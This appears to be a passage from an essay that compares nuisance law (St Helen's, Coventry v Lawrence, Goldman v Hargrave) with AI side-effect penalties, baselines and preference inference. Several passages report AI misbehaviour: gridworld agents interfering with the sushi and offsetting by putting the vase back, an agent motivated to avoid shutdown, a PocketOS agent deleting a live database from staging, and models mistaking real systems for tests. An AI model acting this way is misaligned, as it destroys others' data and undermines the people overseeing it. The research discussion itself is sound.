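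Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld where two agents each need to build a box in a factory. They share one key, and an agent that leaves without returning it prevents the other from finishing. In the version where both work at once, the first agent receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the second agent's reward at every step. Less negative scores are better.

| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
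|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent starts to return the key once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, because it loses 1 by doing so and the other agent gains 90. The same calculation gave 0.4 on the shared servers. Above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, but it loses 8 and the other gains 8, so the total does not improve. In a related experiment where the agents took turns, a high weight led the first agent to carry materials for the second, which could have fetched them itself with the same effort or less.

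These results show that a small weight on other people's welfare can prevent a large and easily avoidable harm, the case § 830 covers. The researchers told the agent what other people want, so the results don't show that an agent can work this out itself. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved how to obtain realistic estimates. They also point out that an agent that expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind may have a reason never to finish. Designers could also make $\alpha_2$ negative, so that the agent gains from other people's losses, as the landowner hoped to do by disturbing the foxes.

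An earlier method does not need such estimates. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had the agent estimate another's welfare from the reward it would receive itself if the two changed places. They see methods like theirs as a complement to impact measures. Putting oneself in a neighbour's position works only if the two want some of the same things. An agent that gets no reward from a report arriving on time would see no loss to its neighbour when the report is late.

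Even if a designer knew exactly what each team wanted, there would still be a problem of scale, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also raise. Different people's rewards may use very different units, with no obvious exchange rate between them. If each team on the servers reported its own losses, a team that put its loss from a late report at 6,000 could stop everyone else's work, whether it was lying or really did care that much. Nuisance law deals with both possibilities by judging harm by its effect on an ordinary person, though this sometimes means ignoring a real loss such as the paper merchant's. A designer could do something similar by penalizing the agent a standard amount for each hour of delay, based on the usual loss from delays, and letting teams with unusual needs apply in advance for a higher rate.

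## Should the same act be judged differently in different places?

Under the locality principle in nuisance law, how much noise, smell or dust neighbours must tolerate depends on the character of the area. English judges developed the principle in disputes over a copper works, a confectioner's kitchen and a racetrack. A standard charge for each hour of delay, by contrast, would be the same for a test machine that nobody is waiting for as for the server that takes customers' orders.

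### Copper, sweets and stock cars

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, set out the principle in *St Helen's Smelting v Tipping* (1865). Tipping owned a manor house and 1,300 acres near St Helens, an industrial town in north-west England. Sulphuric acid from a copper works half a mile from his estate damaged his trees and crops. The town itself had six more copper works, as Steel recounts in *The Locality Principle in Private Nuisance* (2017), and the company argued that smelting was reasonable in such an area. A jury still awarded Tipping about £361, roughly £40,000 in modern money, and he won every appeal.

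In a passage reproduced in e-lawresources' *St Helen's Smelting Co v Tipping*, Lord Westbury distinguished personal discomfort from "material injury" to property, which lawyers generally take to mean physical damage. Whether discomfort amounts to a nuisance depends greatly on where it occurs. People who live in a town must put up with the trades that the town needs, and they cannot complain when someone opens a well-run shop next door. But location does not excuse a trade that causes material injury to a neighbour's property, which is why the company could not defend itself by pointing to the other chimneys.

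*Sturges v Bridgman* (1879) concerned discomfort from noise. A London confectioner had pounded ingredients in two large mortars for more than twenty years when a doctor whose garden backed onto his kitchen built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The noise disrupted the doctor's work, and he sued. The confectioner's lawyer warned that if the doctor won, anyone could build a house among the tanneries of Bermondsey and then have them closed. Lord Justice Thesiger answered that what would be a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a wealthy address, might not be one in Bermondsey. The streets around the doctor's house were mainly residential, and he won even though the confectioner had been using the mortars before the consulting room was built.

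*Coventry v Lawrence* applied the principle in the Suffolk countryside. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment, *Coventry and others (Respondents) v Lawrence and another (Appellants)* (2014), a stadium there received planning permission (a local authority's consent to a use of land) for speedway racing in 1975. Stock car racing began in 1984, and motocross riders later used a track behind the stadium. Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields moved into a nearby bungalow in 2006 and sued over the noise two years later. The trial judge considered noise levels at established circuits elsewhere and ordered the operators to keep to a limit. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because it thought the judge should have treated the permitted racing as part of the area's character. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the order in 2014.

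### Why acid is different from noise

Steel, developing an argument by Allan Beever, explains much of the principle by how much people must give up to avoid disturbing each other. Suppose the law capped the noise reaching a neighbour's wall at 30 decibels. A farmer half a mile from the next house could make a great deal of noise, while a family in a terrace might break the law by washing up. People who live close together are all better off if each lets the others make more noise. Physical damage is different because neighbours would rarely gain from being allowed to burn each other's trees.

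The same reasoning works on the shared servers. Every team gains from a rule that lets each slow the others a little, but no team gains from a general licence to delete other teams' files. A designer could therefore bar destruction of other people's data in every setting and let the tolerated delay vary:

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{ok}}(s)} \big[\, r(s,a) - \lambda \max(D - \theta_z,\; 0) \,\big]$$

As before, $A_{\text{ok}}(s)$ is the set of permitted actions and $D$ is the total interference, but the tolerated amount $\theta_z$ now depends on the setting $z$. If the tolerance is 60 minutes on test machines and 5 minutes on live ones, a 30-minute delay has no penalty on a test machine and a penalty of 25λ on a live one. Deleting another team's only copy of a file is not permitted on either.

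An agent may break things on a test machine if their owners have agreed. The rule in *St Helen's* protected Tipping from damage by somebody else, but he was free to cut down his own trees. Likewise, engineers who create a throwaway database for an agent can let it delete everything in it. But test machines sometimes also hold things whose owners have not agreed, such as a colleague's unsaved experiment, and the rule still protects those.

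The main reason to keep this bar the same everywhere is that an agent may mistake a real system for part of an exercise, as the Claude models did in Anthropic's tests. An agent that relaxes every rule in a simulation would then act on the real system without restraint, while one that only allows more time for reporting would make some reports late.

An act should also be judged by the setting where it causes harm. Steel notes that courts look at the immediate surroundings of the claimant's land. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment but deleted a live database, so it would have been wrong to judge the deletion by what is tolerable in staging.

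*A Fairly Helpful Clew* (Gardner, 2026) describes how American courts similarly separated a nuisance per se, which is unlawful or objectionable anywhere, from a nuisance per accidens, which depends on its location and the harm it does. Zoning then replaced much of this judgment by the courts with maps that fix each district's permitted uses in advance. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Euclid v. Ambler* in 1926, remarking that a nuisance may be only a right thing in the wrong place, like a pig in the parlour. Gardner thinks American zoning went too far because it restricted density and ordinary shops, which courts had never treated as nuisances.

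Labelling machines "test" or "live" is a form of zoning. Like a property boundary, a label spares the agent from investigating who depends on a machine. But like zoning, labels don't account for the actual harm in each case, so the agent can't restart an idle service on a live machine but can disrupt a test machine that another team has come to rely on. Labels still seem the better default, provided teams can mark exceptions.

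### What kind of area is it?

Under *Coventry*, locality was one of several factors a court considered. Chen (2026) argues in *The Unfinished Architecture of Private Nuisance* that *Fearn v Tate Gallery* made locality nearly decisive, because a use that is ordinary for the area now escapes liability however much it interferes with the neighbours. Courts therefore need a reliable way to describe an area, which Chen finds they lack.

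Many areas have no single character. The trial judge in *Fearn* found a mixture of homes, culture, tourism and commerce around the gallery. The majority did not explain how that mixture affected the result, and relied instead on the absence of any other viewing platform nearby. Chen objects that counting similar uses overlooks how one large use, such as a football stadium among houses, can change what everyone nearby must expect. If the shared servers handle 200 small jobs and one billing run that takes half the processors, an agent that counts jobs would reach a different view of the servers' character than one that measures processor time. Chen would consider a use's scale, permanence and how far it is integrated into the area, so that a dominant use could influence the standard without setting it alone.

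It is also unclear which activities to leave out. Lord Neuberger, who gave the main judgment in *Coventry*, excluded unlawful ones, which makes sense because illegal dumping should not become acceptable in a neighbourhood just because there is a lot of it. However, he would perhaps have included a use that lacked planning permission if it was likely to get it. Chen points out that using land without permission is prohibited in England only if the authority orders the owner to stop and the owner ignores the order. The stadium had a certificate for its stock-car racing. Authorities grant such certificates to uses that have broken planning rules for so long, typically ten years, that nobody can enforce the rules against them. Neuberger treated the certificate only as evidence that the racing had gone on for ten years, although by his own reasoning it was evidence for leaving the racing out.

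Chen suggests asking what members of a community are entitled to expect from one another. They can expect their neighbours to follow planning controls and not to commit a nuisance against anybody. This test is clearer than "unlawful", but it doesn't settle how quickly a community must accept change.

Neuberger also held that a defendant's own activity counts towards the area's character only so far as it is not a nuisance. Steel regards this as circular, since a court cannot tell whether the activity is a nuisance until it has described the area. Suppose neighbours must tolerate any noise up to the level of the loudest lawful use, and the loudest use is the racetrack. If the track may lawfully make 40 decibels, anything louder is a nuisance, but if it may make 80, that level is normal for the area and therefore lawful. Both answers are self-consistent. Neuberger proposed going back and forth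 between the two questions, but the court would still need a first description of the area, and in this example that description decides the case.

Steel would avoid the circularity by counting the defendant's activity as part of the area's character unless it is unlawful for some reason other than nuisance. Chen replies that after *Fearn* this would excuse almost every defendant.

An agent that learns what is normal from the server's logs could have the same circular problem. Suppose it may exceed last month's peak load by up to 10%, and does so by the full 10% every month. After a year the peak is about three times as high ($1.1^{12} \approx 3.1$), but the load never looked unusual. The designer can prevent this by excluding the agent's own jobs from the calculation, along with those of any other agent that follows the same rule. Even then, the logs may include a month when a faulty program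 swamped the machines, and somebody has to tell the agent that nobody had accepted that load.

### Planning permission and the operator's permission

The judges in *Coventry* disagreed about how far planning permission changes what neighbours must bear. The Court of Appeal, as quoted in e-lawresources' *Coventry v Lawrence*, had held that permission could change an area's character once the owner put it into effect, so that activities that would otherwise be a nuisance might no longer be one. Lord Neuberger rejected this because he thought it wrong in principle for a planning authority to take away a property owner's right to object without compensation. Parliament can authorise a nuisance by statute, but it has not given planning authorities that power. Lord Carnwath agreed that the racing was a nuisance but thought that some strategic planning decisions, made after weighing public and private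 interests, could change an area's character.

All five judges accepted that the terms of a planning permission could be useful evidence. If an authority has decided that noise is acceptable in an area from 8.30 in the morning, a court can reasonably start from that time when a neighbour argues for 9.30. But permission did not protect the motocross track's operators in *Coventry*, even though the permissions limited both the noise and the number of events, according to St John's Chambers' *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014). Chen reads *Fearn* as ruling out planning considerations altogether when a court decides whether there is a nuisance.

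An agent's operator, the company or person who deploys it and sets its permissions, is in a similar position to the planning authority. If the operator tells the agent that it may use every processor until morning, the agent has authority to run the job, but the other teams have not agreed to receive their reports late. In the formula, the operator's permission can add actions to $A_{\text{ok}}$, but it should not reduce $D$, the measure of what other people suffer. The agent would still throttle the job if that greatly reduced the harm to the other teams with little loss to the operator.

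The comparison is less exact within a company, because its management can decide between its own teams much as Parliament can between neighbours. A setting chosen by one team's manager is more like a planning permission, and no decision by the company binds outsiders. An agent that keeps questioning explicit instructions may also annoy people until they switch to one that does not. Carnwath's distinction suggests a compromise, in which the agent could give full weight to a permission that names the harm and was given after consulting the people affected, and treat a general "go ahead" as evidence of what is usually acceptable.

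### Less protection for poorer areas

Thesiger's comparison of Belgrave Square with Bermondsey has a reputation for snobbery. If people must tolerate more noise and smell where there is already a lot of both, those who can only afford to live near factories will have weaker rights than those who live on a quiet square. The Law Gazette reported that Lord Leggatt responded to this criticism in *Fearn*, saying that Thesiger was answering a lawyer's hypothetical about tanneries and did not mean that residents of smart neighbourhoods deserve more protection.

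That may clear Thesiger, but it does not change what happens to people who live beside a tannery. Steel also notes that courts have sometimes distinguished between residential areas by their "class". He offers a better reply: everyone has a right to the same balance between their own interests and their neighbour's, but that balance gives different results where people live closer together. This reply fails when two districts, one industrial and one residential, are equally crowded, because avoiding noise may be equally burdensome in both.

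The law also cannot assume that residents agreed to the noise by living there, because factories may arrive after them and many people cannot afford to move. Steel concludes that locality can justify only very small extra burdens without compensation, and that there should be a limit to the interference anyone has to accept, wherever they live. In deciding what is normal for an area, he would also disregard interference that local factories could cheaply avoid. German law similarly requires people to tolerate a substantial interference only if it is typical of the place and nobody could prevent it at reasonable cost.

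A designer can add an upper limit by capping $\theta_z$ in every setting, although Chen thinks such a limit is incompatible with *Fearn*. Without a cap, an agent might learn that one team's reports are always late and conclude that another hour's delay makes no difference, even though the team is late because it has the oldest machines.

### Learning the local standard from the state of a place

Most local standards are unwritten, but the condition of a place often shows how people treat it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should do the same.

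Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. A person called Alice has been acting in a room for some time before the robot arrives, and the robot sees only the state she left, $s_0$. For each reward function $R_A$ that might describe what Alice wants, it calculates

$$p(s_0 \mid R_A) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid R_A)$$

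where each $h$ is a possible history of Alice's actions that ends in $s_0$. The calculation assumes that Alice nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when there is little between them. The robot looks for the $R_A$ that makes the observed state most likely, with some allowance for what was plausible beforehand. It then pursues $R_A + w R_{\text{task}}$, where $w$ sets how heavily its own task counts.

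An unbroken vase can be evidence that the person walking past it cares about it. As a simplified example, suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that on each trip she had a 50% chance of breaking the vase if she didn't care about it but only a 1% chance if she did. The probability that the vase survives all ten trips is about 0.001 if she doesn't care and 0.90 if she does, so its survival is over 900 times more likely if she cares. After one trip, it would be only about twice as likely. If her route never went near the vase, we would learn nothing from its survival.

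Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives in small gridworlds, telling the robot where Alice had started.

| What the robot should do | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
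| Pick apples, with no task reward | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Put a battery in the train, which the task reward mentions | pass | only at a low weight | only at a low weight | pass |
| Put a battery in the train, which the task reward omits | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The battery tests show the advantage of inferring preferences over penalizing impact. Both impact penalties discourage using up a battery because doing so is irreversible. The robot that inferred preferences saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted it to run. The penalty for any change did worst with the moving train, because the robot immediately broke the train to keep its position from changing.

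The distant vase shows the opposite weakness. Alice never had occasion to avoid it, so the robot learned nothing about it and walked through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she would have met the vase, and it then avoided the vase. The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice had been there, because it learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone but can miss what she was trying to do. For example, if it assumes she had a hundred steps and collected only two apples, it can conclude that she didn't care about apples.

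These worlds were tiny, and the robot had an exact model of how they worked and a list of the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of those assumptions by using neural networks to learn the relevant features and work backwards from the observed state. In simulated robots, the method could reproduce a particular skill from a single state. This is a considerable advance in scale, but the experiments tested whether a robot could copy a movement, which is different from testing whether it would leave a stranger's property alone.

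The method can learn only from things that would look different if people had not cared about them. An old backup is probably there for a reason if somebody clears out the disk every month, but it may be rubbish if nobody has ever tidied the disk. Shah and colleagues add that people value some things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

Inferring people's wishes from the state of a place also assumes that they could have arranged it differently. Residents may stay on a noisy street because they cannot afford to leave, and a team whose disk is always full may have spent a year asking for a larger one. An agent relying on this inference would treat the residents as tolerant of noise and the team as tolerant of a full disk. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred reward conflicts with the stated task, the robot might tell Alice and ask her what she wants.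 On the shared servers, the agent would have to ask the team with the full disk as well as its own user.

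## What is the harm measured against?

Suppose an agent's overnight job delays another team's report until 9 a.m. The report is six hours late measured against when it would otherwise have arrived (3 a.m.), but two hours late measured against when the company had promised it (7 a.m.). Any penalty for the delay therefore depends on the baseline. Impact penalties usually use a prediction of what would have happened without the agent's actions, whereas nuisance law uses what the neighbour had a right to.

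### Three baselines and how they fail

Krakovna and colleagues distinguished three baselines in 2018:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its most recent action.

The starting-state baseline works when only the agent changes the environment. To show what happens otherwise, the researchers built a gridworld with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal, in another square, equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have changed the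 world irreversibly. The researchers call this interference.

The inaction baseline removes the problem, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt, which stopped the penalty.

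The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so undoing the task later doesn't reduce the penalty. But comparing only the states immediately after the action would miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Designers therefore compare two simulated futures, one with the latest action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing further.

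Even then, the agent may not prevent damage that its own actions would cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty. Under a penalty on all change, such as AUP, closing the door would even add to the penalty, because it saves a vase that would by then break by default.

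Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both restore the baseline, but people want the agent to do only the first. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase intact was the reason for taking it off the belt. In 2021 they knew of no baseline that captured this difference, and they considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

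Both inaction baselines also need a safe meaning for "doing nothing". A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. A stepwise penalty would therefore not penalize an agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The designer could make "keep following the road" the default, but would need a different default for each kind of task.

### Keeping future tasks possible

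The 2020 paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Its method gives the agent a bonus for the future tasks it could still complete. Each task is to reach one particular state, and the method treats all states as equally likely goals.

On its own, this bonus leads the agent to grab the sushi, because some future tasks need it. The researchers therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing from the start. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

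$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\, \min\big(\gamma^{n_i},\, \gamma^{n'_i}\big)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $n_i$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and $n'_i$ is the number the imaginary agent would need. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and β sets the weight of the bonus. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

If the person eats the sushi in the inaction baseline, no later task involving that dish is possible there, so $\gamma^{n'_i}$ is 0. The smaller of the two terms is then 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent gets no bonus for rescuing the dish. But tasks involving a vase that would have survived in the baseline count towards the bonus until the agent breaks it.

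The bonus for a task can never exceed $\gamma^{n'_i}$, which is what an agent gets by doing nothing. This proves that the method avoids interference, because an agent with no task to perform cannot earn more by interfering than by doing nothing. Chance events complicate this. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should neither stop the visitor on that occasion nor break the vase on the other nine. To get this right, it needs to know what this visitor would have done, and the researchers could not say how to find that out outside a simulation.

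The method was tested on the sushi belt, a vase in the agent's path, a box that could get stuck in a corner, and two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may push boxes into places where it cannot retrieve them. The figures are averages per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two coins: side effects | Three coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
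| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task was irreversible, as the simple unreachability penalty had. The exact future-task method did well wherever it could run, but its approximation still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle.

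In a world without chance events, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so its main contribution is the reasoning behind the penalty. The method also reintroduces offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward this large could outweigh the side effects of the finished state, that some tasks have no finished state, and that an agent still earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off.

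Some recent tests of language-model agents avoid predicting what would have happened without the agent's action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares each change with an explicit list of authorised changes, so the baseline is what the agent was permitted to do. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that such tests focus on actions that alter something and treat unnecessary reading as, at most, a wasted step. It studies cases in which merely reading an item prevents the agent from making a change it will need to make later. A check for unauthorised changes would miss that loss, but a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had not read the item would reveal it.

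Theoretical work still uses a form of inaction as its baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with a world in which nobody deployed it. Any worse result is detrimental, but some detrimental results, such as a broken vase, are not catastrophic. The paper therefore adds a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The closer the agent brings the world to that value, the more catastrophic its performance.

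Never deploying an agent is different from deploying one that does nothing. Suppose a team stopped making backups because it expected an agent to make them. If the agent does nothing, the team may lose data it would have kept had it never deployed the agent.

### Losses that are not wrongs

A house may lose its view, and much of its value, when a neighbour builds in front of it. This would count as harm under both inaction baselines, but English law gives the owner no general right to a view. The classic authority is *Aldred's Case* (1610), in which a man successfully sued over the stench of his neighbour's pigsty. In the report of the case, a judge also says that blocking the air or light to long-established windows could be a wrong, because a house needs both, but that a view is only a pleasure.

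The House of Lords took a similar approach in *Hunter v Canary Wharf* (1997). A tower about 250 metres tall in London's Docklands interfered with television reception in hundreds of homes. The judges held that this was not a nuisance, because landowners may generally build on their own land even if the building blocks something that used to reach their neighbours. Neighbours still have some protection, since planning authorities can refuse permission for a tower.

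Lawyers call a loss without a legal wrong *damnum absque injuria*. The owner of a burger stand suffers one when a rival opens nearby and takes customers. If the law treated every such loss as a wrong, the first trader on a street could forbid competition.

A designer can use entitlements in a penalty by recording what each team has a right to expect. For late reports, the chargeable delay might be

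$$D = \max\big(t - \max(t', e),\; 0\big)$$

where $t$ is when the report arrives, $t'$ is when it would have arrived without the agent's job, and $e$ is the promised time. In the opening example this gives 9 − 7 = 2 hours. If an unrelated fault would have held the report until eight anyway, the agent is responsible for only one hour.

This formula would let the agent hold every report until seven even if nobody gained from the delay. A small penalty for delays that end before seven would discourage that. The larger problem is that the formula only works if somebody makes promises, and people rely on many things that nobody has promised them.

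### Who was there first?

A starting-state baseline favours whatever was there first. English courts have generally refused to favour the earlier party when a defendant argues that the claimant "came to the nuisance". In *Bliss v Hall* (1838), a candle-maker had been producing foul vapours for three years when a neighbour moved in, but the neighbour still won the lawsuit.

If he had won, the first noisy or smelly business in an empty street could have determined how the surrounding land could be used, without paying anyone. But newcomers can often see what they are moving next to and may have paid less for the land because of it, in which case they profit if a court stops the activity.

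In *Coventry v Lawrence*, the case about the racing stadium, Lord Neuberger suggested a compromise. People who go on using land much as it was used before can complain of an older activity. If they build on the land or change its use, however, it "may well be wrong" to hold the defendant liable when five conditions are met, as Chen sets out:

- The activity affects only the senses and does no physical damage.
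- It was not a nuisance before the claimant built or changed the use.
- It is reasonable and otherwise lawful.
- The defendant carries it on in a reasonable way.
- It causes no greater nuisance than it did when the claimant built or changed the use.

Chen finds several gaps in this. Suppose someone builds a house on the last empty plot beside a noisy factory and a row of fifty homes. The factory was not a nuisance to the empty plot, but it may already have been one to the fifty homes, and Neuberger did not say which matters. He also did not say exactly when a gradual change of use takes place. He said the doctor beat the confectioner in *Sturges v Bridgman* because the doctor had only extended an existing building, but his conditions do not mention extensions.

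The suggestion was not necessary to the decision in *Coventry*, so later courts need not follow it. In *Fearn v Tate Gallery*, Lord Leggatt said that the suggestion might need to be revisited, and that the flat owners would have won even if the viewing platform had come first. Chen thinks all five conditions would have appeared to be met in that situation, so the *Coventry* suggestion and Lord Leggatt's approach could produce opposite results.

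Someone who has openly caused a nuisance for 20 years, without force or permission, may still acquire a right to continue. Lawyers call this prescription. The 20 years begin only when the activity becomes a nuisance to the neighbour. The confectioner in *Sturges* had used his mortars for more than 20 years, but they had not been a nuisance until the doctor built his consulting room.

The stepwise baseline is far more lenient. If an agent starts a program that slows everyone else's work and leaves it running, the harm counts against the agent only once, at the start. From the next step onwards the running program is part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to stop it. The starting-state baseline leaves out anyone who arrives later. If a team launches a new service a year after the agent began work, the service isn't in that baseline, so damage to it doesn't count as harm. An inaction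 baseline would include the service, as long as the agent keeps its forecast up to date.

### When doing nothing is wrong

An inaction baseline never penalises an agent that does nothing, because the agent's world and the baseline are identical. Courts, however, have sometimes held people liable for doing nothing while a natural hazard spread from their land.

In 1961, lightning set fire to a tall gum tree on Goldman's land in Western Australia. He had the tree cut down but left it to burn out, although he could have put out the fire with water. A few days later the wind rose and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. Goldman had not started the fire, but in *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967) the Privy Council, then Australia's highest court of appeal, held him liable because he knew of the danger and could have removed it with little effort.

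The English Court of Appeal applied the same principle in *Leakey v National Trust* (1980). Earth and rubble had been slipping from a steep hill in Somerset onto the properties below. When a large crack appeared, the residents warned the National Trust, which owned the hill. The Trust replied that it was not responsible for natural movements of land, and a serious landslip followed a few weeks later. The court held that occupiers must take reasonable steps against natural hazards they know or ought to know about.

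What an occupier can reasonably be expected to do depends partly on their own means, whereas the test for noise and smells is based on an ordinary person. An occupier with little money or strength may only have to warn the neighbours, or let them come in and do the work.

If the penalty is measured against inaction, an agent looking after Goldman's land could let the fire spread without being penalized. A penalty on all change would penalize it for putting the fire out. Krakovna and colleagues defend the first result, arguing that bad outcomes of the default course of action are not side effects, because the agent does not cause them. This definition is sensible. The courts also accepted that Goldman had not caused the lightning, but they held that he had a duty because he controlled the land. A designer who wants an agent to deal with hazards should therefore make that part of its job, since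 an impact penalty will not give it that duty.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested what a side-effect penalty does when somebody needs help. In their gridworld, a person is trapped in a large vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The task rewards only reaching a goal quickly. When the vat stood on the shortest path, an agent with no penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because it was taking a shortcut. Adding the penalty cut the rate to 0.3%. Also adding a term for the trapped person's welfare raised it to 99.8%. When the vat was off to one side, agents without that term never rescued the person.

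The agent estimated the person's welfare by putting itself in their place, which worked partly because it could get trapped in a vat too.

A general duty to help could also lead to interference again, for example if an agent removed the diner's sushi because it judged the dish unhealthy. The duty in *Goldman* is narrower, since it falls on the occupier of the land where the hazard arises. A similar rule for the shared servers would cover the folders and programs the agent manages. If a power cut leaves one of its log files growing fast enough to fill the disk, the agent should stop the growth, or at least warn the other teams. The duty would not let the agent enter another team's closed account.

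### Does every baseline assume an allocation of rights?

People don't have to give a stranger their bread, but they may not take the stranger's. Many also think that they don't have to save a stranger from a train, but may not push one in front of it. Property rights could explain both judgments. If a person's life and welfare belong to that person, others may not damage them but have no duty to improve them. On this view, people distinguish harming from not helping because clear ownership lets those with conflicting aims live together peacefully, not because a harm is worse for the victim when someone causes it than when someone allows it.

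This account fits the sushi example well. Taking the dish seems wrong because it belongs to the diner. If the diner had stolen it from the agent's user, the user might want the agent to take it back, but the inaction baseline would be the same in both cases. That baseline protects whatever people would have kept without the agent, including stolen goods.

There are several good replies. Property may have grown out of moral feelings about harm rather than the other way round. It also gives way to stronger claims, since most people would excuse someone who took someone else's car to get an injured person to hospital. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposes an explanation that does not involve rights. He suggests that brains keep track of actions much more easily than omissions because a person does only a few things at any moment and leaves countless others undone.

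The philosopher Warren Quinn bases his account on rights without reducing them to property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that doing harm and allowing it conflict with different rights, and that the right against doing harm is much harder to override.

The most useful reply for a designer is that it is usually easier to predict that breaking something will hurt its owner than that an intervention will help. A duty to help everyone would also leave no time for anything else. These are good reasons for an agent to hesitate before intervening, regardless of who owns the property involved. But they do not determine which losses the agent should avoid while doing its job, or whether a blocked view is one of them.

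The mathematics shows where rights come in. Krakovna and colleagues give a general form that covers both relative reachability and AUP:

$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Suppose each $x$ is a person, $V_x$ is how well things go for that person, and $w_x$ is the weight the designer gives them. The actual state is $s$, and the inaction baseline is $s'$. If $f$ leaves the differences as they are, one person's gain cancels another's loss. The baseline then only adds an amount the agent cannot change, so it does not affect the agent's choice. The baseline matters when $f$ does something else, such as counting only losses.

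For example, an hour of processor time might be worth 10 to one team and 12 to another. If gains cancel losses and both teams have equal weight, an agent that minimises $d$ gives the hour to the second team, whatever the baseline. If only losses count, the agent gives the hour to whichever team has it in the baseline.

Not every baseline assumes an allocation of rights. A forecast of what would happen without the agent doesn't assign rights to anyone, and when only one person's preferences count, as in the definition by Marklund and colleagues, there are no competing claims to settle. But when people's interests conflict and the penalty counts only losses, the baseline determines who gets to keep what. If one team had taken over most of the processors before the agent arrived, an agent assigned to share them fairly would be penalized for every hour of processor time it gave back to the other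 teams.

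## Should a harmful activity be stopped, or allowed at a price?

Even when everyone agrees which team is entitled to the processors between midnight and four, another team may need them more on a particular night. The second team's agent might have to ask for consent, or it might be free to use the processors without asking and pay for the time. Courts make a similar choice after finding a nuisance. They can grant an injunction, which orders the defendant to stop or change the activity, or they can let the activity continue and make the defendant pay damages.

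### Bargaining over harm

The economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that, under certain conditions, this choice does not affect what the neighbours end up doing. He objected to the habit of asking only how to restrain the person who causes harm. Stopping the confectioner's mortars in *Sturges v Bridgman* would harm the confectioner, and letting them run would harm the doctor, so he saw the problem as how to avoid the more serious harm.

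His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's field. A herd of two destroys three tons of crops a year, a herd of three destroys six, and a ton sells for $1. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third animal adds $3 to his costs. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 on top of his other costs. The law affects who ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

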